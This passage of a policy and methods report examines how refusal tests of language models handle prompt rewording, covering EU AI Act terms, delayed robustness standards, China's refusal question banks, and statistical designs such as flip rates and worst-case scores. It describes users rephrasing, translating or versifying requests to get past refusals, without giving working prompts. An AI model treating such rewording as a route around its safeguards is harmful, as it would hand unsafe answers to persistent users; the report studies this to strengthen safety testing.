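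The study also undercuts Bisconti and colleagues' claim by concluding that public benchmarks alone cannot provide enough evidence for the risk assessment the Code requires. If so, the Code already requires more than a static benchmark score, and the problem is whether providers and regulators will insist on it.

### What "robust" and "consistent" mean in the Act

The Act's terms don't settle whether its testing rules assume that refusals are consistent. Nolte and colleagues read "robustness" in Article 15 as protection of a high-risk system against unintended problems, such as errors or noisy data, and "cybersecurity" as protection against deliberate attacks, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

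On this reading, robustness covers an ordinary paraphrase, and cybersecurity covers a poem written to get past a refusal. The standard for robustness is arguably stricter, because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because providers have more control over unintended problems. The distinction is hard to apply to refusals, since two users could send the same words for different reasons.

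Article 55 explicitly requires cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent requirement for robustness against unintended problems. The Act therefore covers deliberate attempts to defeat refusals more clearly than accidental differences in phrasing. Their analysis predates the Code, whose requirements for external validity and working safeguards fill part of this gap. If a developer builds such a model into a high-risk system, the rules for high-risk systems also apply.

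The Act doesn't define "consistently" in Article 15 either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that consistent performance could mean low variance in a measure such as accuracy over time. A model that refused 90% of a fixed set of prompts every month would be consistent in this sense, even if it answered many of the refused prompts when users rephrased them.

The choice of metric also matters. Nolte and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on original and altered inputs. If a rule required regulators to compare only average refusal rates in the same way, the five models in the paraphrase experiment would look robust, because plain paraphrase barely changed their averages. Yet those models refused many requests in some wordings and not in others.

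### The missing robustness standard

Technical standards should eventually make these terms more precise for high-risk systems. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards on subjects including accuracy and robustness. Following a standard is voluntary, but it can give a provider a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks that the standard accurately reflects the law and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

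The standards were originally due in April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the work, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

The first standard to reach the final stage, EN 18286, covers quality management. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It deals with how a company organises its work and doesn't set a test for robustness. A draft standard on cybersecurity went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page lists January 2027 as its publication date.

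Plans for standardising robustness have changed. In *AI trustworthiness framework*, Germany's standards body, DIN, describes a project begun in May 2025 that was to cover accuracy and robustness together in the second part of a series. By July 2026, the second part was about transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Accuracy now has its own part, the fourth, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

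Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, doesn't include robustness among the main European projects in its July list. Work on it may still be under way, because the list names only 17 of the 35 European standards in development. An international series on the robustness of neural networks already exists, but following it doesn't by itself give a presumption of conformity with the Act. Providers of high-risk systems therefore still have no harmonised robustness standard that specifies how many wordings to test, or whether to vary them at all.

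### Letting providers decide, or setting a number

Without such rules, providers have much freedom. Martino Lena argued in November 2026 that they still largely decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The Code requires them to justify some choices, such as the level of risk they accept, but leaves them room to decide which justifications are adequate. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where providers make such judgments. Each provider would have to state what it chose and why, and the Office could then compare providers.

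The number of wordings in a refusal test would fit well on such a list. A provider that tested only one wording would have to present that choice as a decision, which outsiders could challenge. Martino Lena's article is an opinion piece and doesn't discuss rewording, but its general criticism applies. The Code gives regulators good grounds to ask for reworded tests, but it doesn't ensure that providers run them.

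China's rules give providers less discretion. Its standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It supports the registration and testing of services that can influence public opinion. Models must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to produce illegal or harmful content, and must answer all others.

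To test this, the standard's reference methods call for two banks of at least 500 questions each, one with questions the model should refuse and one with questions it should answer. Providers must update both at least once a month. The first bank covers 17 types of risk, including terrorism, discrimination and incitement to overthrow the socialist system, with at least 20 questions on each. A refusal rate on these questions therefore measures something rather different from one on AILuminate or HarmBench.

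According to Tech Jack Solutions, a model must refuse at least 95% of a 300-question sample from the first bank and at most 5% of a 300-question sample from the second. Tech Jack Solutions is a commercial website, so its summary is weaker evidence than the standard itself. The standard's main text separately requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be free of the 31 types of risk it lists.

Setting two limits prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. But a sample of 300 is small for a strict threshold. A model that would refuse 93% of such questions still has about a 10% chance of reaching 95% in the sample.

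The Chinese approach also comes closer than the EU's to assuming that refusals are consistent. The instructions for building the question banks specify topics, languages and media such as text and images, but not several wordings of the same request. Updating the banks monthly doesn't test whether refusals hold across wordings either. Suppose a model refuses 96% of the questions in their original wording and 96% in a paraphrase, but answers a different 4% each time. It would pass with either version, even though users could get answers to 8% of the questions by trying both.

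## What would a sound test of prompt variation require?

A sound test sends every request in several wordings that the testers chose in advance. It also separates the effect of wording from the effects of changes in meaning, errors by the judge and chance. Researchers have already tried each part of this design. The hardest part is deciding which wordings to include, because that depends on whose requests the test should represent.

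### Choosing the wordings

Testers first need a rule for when a reworded request is still the same request. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, set three conditions: the rewording adds no content, it removes nothing that matters for judging the request, and a human reader would recognise it as the same request. A restyling that adds a task fails the first condition, so testers who include such restylings should report them separately from plain paraphrases, which can meet all three.

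*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) calls the choice of acceptable wordings "a substantive decision, not a technical one". The paper is a tutorial on using AI models to grade language learners, but its advice also applies to safety tests. Rewordings that alter the meaning exaggerate the effect of wording, while near-copies hide it. Zhou and colleagues guarded against both with software that scored how much text each paraphrase shared with the original, from 0 to 1, and accepted scores between 0.30 and 0.88. The filter catches near-copies well, but it can't replace a check of meaning, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence while barely changing its text.

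Kishore suggests six to ten checked paraphrases, because three or four give a very uncertain estimate of how much wording matters. In the paraphrase experiment, three of the five wordings revealed about 85% of the failures found with all five, but that share could differ for another set of wordings.

Testers should settle the wordings before they see any answers from the models under test. If they keep rewriting a request until a model fails, they are measuring how hard the model is to break, and the result depends on how long they try. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends a similar precaution for capability tests, which is to adjust the prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. The network's ten members include the EU, the UK and the US.

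Publishing the plan before the test, known as preregistration, lets outsiders check whether the testers kept to it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) writes that the practice hardly exists in AI safety evaluation. Gringras preregistered a test of six models on bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The registered sycophancy questions turned out not to measure sycophancy, so Gringras replaced them and recorded the change in a public addendum. The plan should also specify the scoring method. In Gringras's study, a keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

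A good plan also defines how small an effect must be to count as negligible, because a small test can fail to find a statistically significant difference even when one exists. Gringras chose a margin of 2 percentage points either way and called two set-ups equivalent only when the data placed the difference reliably inside it. Applying this margin to rewording takes a fairly large test. Suppose a rewording changes 7% of the safety labels, half in each direction. With 370 requests, the 90% interval for the difference is about ±2.3 points, so the test couldn't show equivalence even if the two averages were identical. With 1,200 requests, the interval shrinks to about ±1.3 points, which is narrow enough to show equivalence in that case.

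Every model should then receive the same text, and the testers should record the settings, including any software around the model. In Gringras's study, one program that split questions into smaller tasks made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better, on the same questions. An average over both models would have hidden most of both changes. The results of a consistency test on a bare model may therefore not apply to a product built on it.

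### Checking the meaning and the judge

People should check that the rewordings preserve intent, because an AI model that misreads a reworded request may also misjudge the answer to it. Kishore recommends that two experts confirm the wordings are equivalent before the test begins. At a minute per rewording, checking five rewordings of each of 1,200 requests would take each expert 100 hours. They would only have to do it once, since every model gets the same text.

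Emmerson and colleagues asked one person to compare 96 rewritten requests with their originals, and that person judged that 83% still tested the same harm. Given the small sample, the true share is probably between 75% and 90%. In the sample, the share was 96% for requests about loss of control but 67% for harmful manipulation, where half of the 16 simple rewordings failed the check. Manipulation is probably harder to reword because the exact phrasing is often part of the harm. Testers can report results with and without the failed rewordings, as Zhou and colleagues did.

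The judge needs a separate check in each style and language, because an overall accuracy figure can hide errors that vary with the wording. If people label 100 unsafe answers in each style and the judge misses 10 of them, the estimated miss rate of 10% for that style is accurate to within about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a judge that misses three times as many unsafe answers in verse as in prose.

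An AI grader can agree closely with human raters and still be biased. Kishore simulated AI graders that favoured longer answers. They agreed with human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another, and the bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human scores with the length of the answer. Researchers testing refusals could run the same check, since prompts in an unusual style may well draw longer answers.

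### Repeats and matched harmless requests

To find the noise floor, testers send the same wording several times and count how often the safety label changes. The number of repeats should match the number of wordings. Five wordings give a model five chances to fail, so testers should compare them with five runs of the original wording. They should do this for every model, at the temperature real users get.

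Broadwater warns that repeated answers may not be fully independent, for example because they share the same server conditions. The calculated uncertainty would then be too small. Spreading the repeats over several days should reduce this problem.

Repeats also show whether a system fails consistently. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two systems can have the same accuracy even though one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails on different tasks in each run. When the failures are consistent, the developer can find and fix the cause.

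Finally, the test needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. A request for help writing a scam email, for instance, could be paired with a request for help recognising one. *Membrane* (2026) describes such pairing as the established method for measuring over-refusal. Matched pairs, which the paraphrase experiment lacked, let testers reword both requests in the same way. If the model refuses both more often after translation, it has become more cautious in general. If it refuses only the harmful request more often, it has become better at telling the two apart.

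### Three ways to count failures

Suppose a test has *N* harmful requests, each in *K* wordings. Let *x*ᵢₖ be 1 if request *i* gets an unsafe answer in wording *k*, and 0 otherwise. Three rates summarise the results:

mean unsafe-answer rate = (1 ÷ *NK*) × Σᵢ Σₖ *x*ᵢₖ

any-wording failure rate = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σᵢ maxₖ *x*ᵢₖ

flip rate = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σᵢ (maxₖ *x*ᵢₖ − minₖ *x*ᵢₖ)

The maximum for a request is 1 if any wording fails. The maximum minus the minimum is 1 only if some wordings fail and others don't. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes similar measures for right and wrong answers: the share of questions answered correctly in every paraphrase, the average accuracy across paraphrases, and the share answered correctly in at least one.

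The mean rate, ideally weighted towards common wordings, suits an ordinary user who asks once in whatever wording comes to mind. For someone who keeps rephrasing until the model complies, the any-wording rate is more suitable, but it understates that person's chances because the test includes only *K* wordings and the person can try more.

The flip rate measures how inconsistently a model responds to different wordings of a request, and so how far a test with a single wording could mislead. It doesn't measure either user's chances. A low flip rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe, since a model that gives unsafe answers to every wording of every request has a flip rate of zero.

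Suppose 1,000 requests are each written in five wordings, and each wording fails on 4% of them. That makes 40 failures per wording and 200 in total, but the other two rates depend on how much the failures overlap.

| Which requests fail | Mean rate | Any-wording rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 40 in every wording | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Independent in each wording | 4% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
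| A different 40 in each wording | 4% | 20% | 20% |

The figure for independent failures is 1 − 0.96⁵. A benchmark that uses one wording per request would give 4% in all three cases, although in the last case a persistent user could get unsafe answers to five times as many requests. Real models seem to fall between the first two cases, as all five models did in the paraphrase experiment.

A persistent user can also send the same wording repeatedly, but few testers have the resources to run each request dozens of times. If a request gets an unsafe answer on 2% of tries, a tester who runs it five times will see no unsafe answers 90% of the time and might record the request as safe. Over 60 tries, however, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is about 70%.

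In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) reduce this error by estimating how the chance of failure per try varies across all the requests, instead of treating each request alone. From five tries per question, they forecast two measures of repeated success over up to 60 tries. The average error fell from 13.7 points to 1.4 on 3,600 science questions, and from 13–15 points to 5–7 on much smaller sets of maths problems. They haven't tried the method on refusals, but it needs only success or failure counts, so it should work for them too if the tries are independent.

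### What the usual error bar leaves out

If a model gives unsafe answers to 4% of 1,200 prompts, the usual 95% error bar is

±1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,200) ≈ ±1.1 percentage points

This treats the 1,200 requests as a random sample from a larger set. Each request was tested in only one wording, so the data contain no information about what would happen with another wording.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute, draws a related distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions that the benchmark represents. Estimates of the second need wider error bars, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. NIST applies this to the choice of questions, but the same reasoning holds for the choice of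 wording.

In the paraphrase experiment, the standard deviation of a model's unsafe-answer rate over the five wordings ranged from about 1 point for GPT-4o to 5.6 for DeepSeek-V3. By a rough calculation, if the standard deviation is 2 points and the benchmark's wording is one random choice among many, accounting for wording widens the error bar from ±1.1 to about √(1.1² + 3.9²), or ±4 points. The actual error bar would be lopsided, since a rate can't fall below zero. Averaging over five random wordings would reduce the error bar to about ±2.

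Repeating a single wording doesn't help with this part of the error. With *W* wordings and *R* runs of each,

error variance = (variance due to wording ÷ *W*) + (variance between runs ÷ *WR*)

Only adding more wordings shrinks the first term. In Kishore's simulated example, a single run of one grading prompt had a reliability of 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Running that prompt five times raised reliability to 0.78, while running four different prompts once each raised it to 0.84. Adding more questions may not help much either. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studied scores taken from models' internal activations, which depended heavily on the text placed around each test item. It estimates that unlimited items would raise reliability only from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited surrounding texts would raise it to 0.541.

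If a model gives no unsafe answers in 300 independent trials with random wordings, the true failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This bound holds only for the population that the wordings came from. If a language model wrote 300 plain English paraphrases, the bound applies to paraphrases of that kind, but not to prompts in verse or Chinese.

### The Systemic Risk Index

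Emmerson and colleagues have used much of this design in their EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard published in September 2026. It scores 18 models on the Code of Practice's four compulsory risks, using 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks.

Each model first gets the test item as published, then four variations: a paraphrase, a change between formal and casual language, a different framing of the question, and a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider its answer. (The follow-up is a second attempt rather than a rewording.) A fifth condition places the request in a simulated workplace, with background documents and pressure to finish a task. The final scores exclude the original wordings, because models may have memorised them in training.

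Users of the dashboard can choose to see either the average result over the new conditions or the average of each item's lowest score. The table shows six of the models, and higher scores mean safer behaviour.

| Model | Original wording | Four variations | Workplace scenarios | Average of the new conditions | Worst case per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
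| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.4 | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

None of the four variations changed any model's average by more than 3.5 points. This fits the earlier finding that ordinary rewording barely changes averages, and extends it to newer models. The scenarios had larger effects in both directions, and 7 of the 18 models were safer in the scenarios than with the original wordings.

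The worst-case scores were lower than the averages, by 14.8 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and up to 36.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have the same average, but their worst-case scores are 14 points apart. Llama's failures must be spread over more items, a difference that the average doesn't show.

The size of the drop depends partly on the number of conditions, because each one gives a model another chance to fail. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time in each condition and its failures are independent. Its average stays at 90% however many conditions testers add, but its worst-case score falls from 90% with one condition to 81% with two, 59% with five and 35% with ten. Adding a condition to the Index could therefore lower every model's grade even if no model had changed. Worst-case scores are comparable only between tests with the same conditions, and testers should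 always report the number of conditions with them.

Scores drop less than they would if failures were independent. If every item had five pass-or-fail conditions, independent failures would lower Claude Sonnet 5's worst-case score to about 47, well below its actual 73. As in the paraphrase experiment, some items tend to fail repeatedly.

The Index records only one score per condition, so it has no noise floor and can't show how much of the drop, if any, is due to chance. Its two AI judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (kappas of 0.78 and 0.79, against 0.82). But people labelled only 96 answers, and the results aren't broken down by condition, so they don't show whether the judges do worse on the long scenarios. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also refused to score 12 of the sampled answers.

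Emmerson and colleagues present the Index as a summary of evidence, not a measure of legal compliance. Users may miss this distinction. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

### Cost, secrecy and retesting

Any company that can train a large model can afford a test like this. Running 1,200 harmful requests in five wordings, plus four extra runs of the original wording, requires 10,800 answers from each model. Matched harmless requests double that to 21,600. If each answer and its grading together cost one cent, the total is $216 per model, though the human checks would cost far more.

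Smaller organisations can cut the cost of a test by running it in stages. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI in software engineering, recommends sampling until the estimate reaches a preset precision or the budget runs out. Testers can also spend more runs on the prompts whose results are still unclear, which *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tried on several benchmarks. If the budget is very small, some prompts may get no runs, and their estimates then depend on the tester's starting assumptions. On the safety benchmark JailbreakBench, the method needed an average of about four answers per prompt before it had sampled every prompt at least once. Testers measuring refusals should therefore run every wording at least once before concentrating on those with unclear results.

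A developer that trains on the test wordings can raise its score without making the model more consistent, so the International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private. But this makes it harder for outsiders to check the test, as with the verse study, whose poems were withheld. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, a sample of the wordings and the full table of labels, and to show the remaining wordings to other evaluators in confidence. NIST has started a programme that tests models on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, though it begins with models that process images as well as text.

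Private wordings don't stay private forever, since a provider can log the prompts testers send. Testers therefore need to replace some of them regularly, and the new ones may be easier or harder than the old ones. To compare their difficulty, testers can run both sets on the same unchanged model. If it gives unsafe answers to 4% of the old prompts and 6% of the new ones, the 2-point difference comes from the prompts. Without this comparison, a change in scores between two editions of a test is hard to interpret, as with the two MLCommons jailbreak benchmarks.

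Researchers need to repeat the test whenever the model version, the system prompt or the filters change. Outsiders may not hear about such changes, because companies can update their models without notice. Kishore therefore advises researchers to record version identifiers and access dates and to keep the raw answers. Rerunning a small fixed subset of the test every month would at least reveal large changes.

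The developer is in the best position to test before release, but it shouldn't choose the wordings alone. It could pick ones its model handles well, or overlook ones it never trained the model on. Independent evaluators have blind spots too. Gringras built the software for *Safety Under Scaffolding* mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models it tested, and therefore calls for another team to repeat the work with a different model. The best arrangement is probably for an outside group to write and hold the wordings, for the developer to give it access to the model and its filters before release, and for a regulator to rerun a sample.

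### Official guidance in 2026

Official guidance covers many of the statistical steps but has little on refusals. NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmarks in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The guide is voluntary and focuses on measuring what models can do.

The draft acknowledges that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format", according to the Princeton researchers' comment. It also notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on the worst case. The researchers asked NIST to make rephrased prompts and repeated runs a standard part of testing. They had tested 14 models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, in more than 500 benchmark runs. The agents often handled technical faults well but struggled when an instruction was rephrased. Between early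 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved only slightly.

The International Network's July 2026 guide recommends most of what a refusal test needs: repeated trials, a calculation of how many items to include, human checks of the judge, and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. It also notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires internal and external validity. But the guide does not cover refusal testing or other tests of safeguards. In August, NIST released a draft framework to help organisations design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). People who test refusals therefore have to adapt advice written for other purposes and choose their prompt wordings without official guidance.

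### Is there a population of wordings?

A statistician might object that a statement such as "the model fails on 5% of rewordings" has no clear meaning. An error bar describes how a sample relates to a population, and nobody has defined the population of ways to word a request. There are infinitely many wordings, and people use some more often than others. Zhou and colleagues concede that their five wordings are not a sample from any defined population.

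The objection is correct about such statements, but it applies equally to benchmarks with one wording, where the problem is harder to see. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation* (2024) points out that benchmark prompts are generally not a random sample of real use, and that the relevant distribution depends on the use case.

Testers can draw some conclusions without defining a population of wordings. If a model gives an unsafe answer to a reworded request, and repeated runs and human checks confirm it, the failure is real, however unusual the wording. Apart from errors and chance, the any-wording rate for a fixed set is a lower bound on the rate a persistent user could achieve. Testers can also compare models on a fixed set, as long as they limit the conclusion to that set.

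For ordinary users, testers can define a population of phrasings by studying how people write. A provider with a popular chatbot could sample its users' phrasings of common requests, much as OpenAI replays real conversations. This works less well for harmful requests, which are rare and which people may phrase differently once they expect a refusal.

The choice of prompt population can still change which model looks safer. In the paraphrase experiment, GPT-4o-mini gave fewer unsafe answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the original English (7.6% against 14.9%) but more in Chinese (13.5% against 7.8%). GPT-4o-mini therefore has the lower average unless more than about 56% of requests are in Chinese. Both rankings are valid, so testers should publish the rate for each kind of wording so that readers can weight the rates to match their own users.
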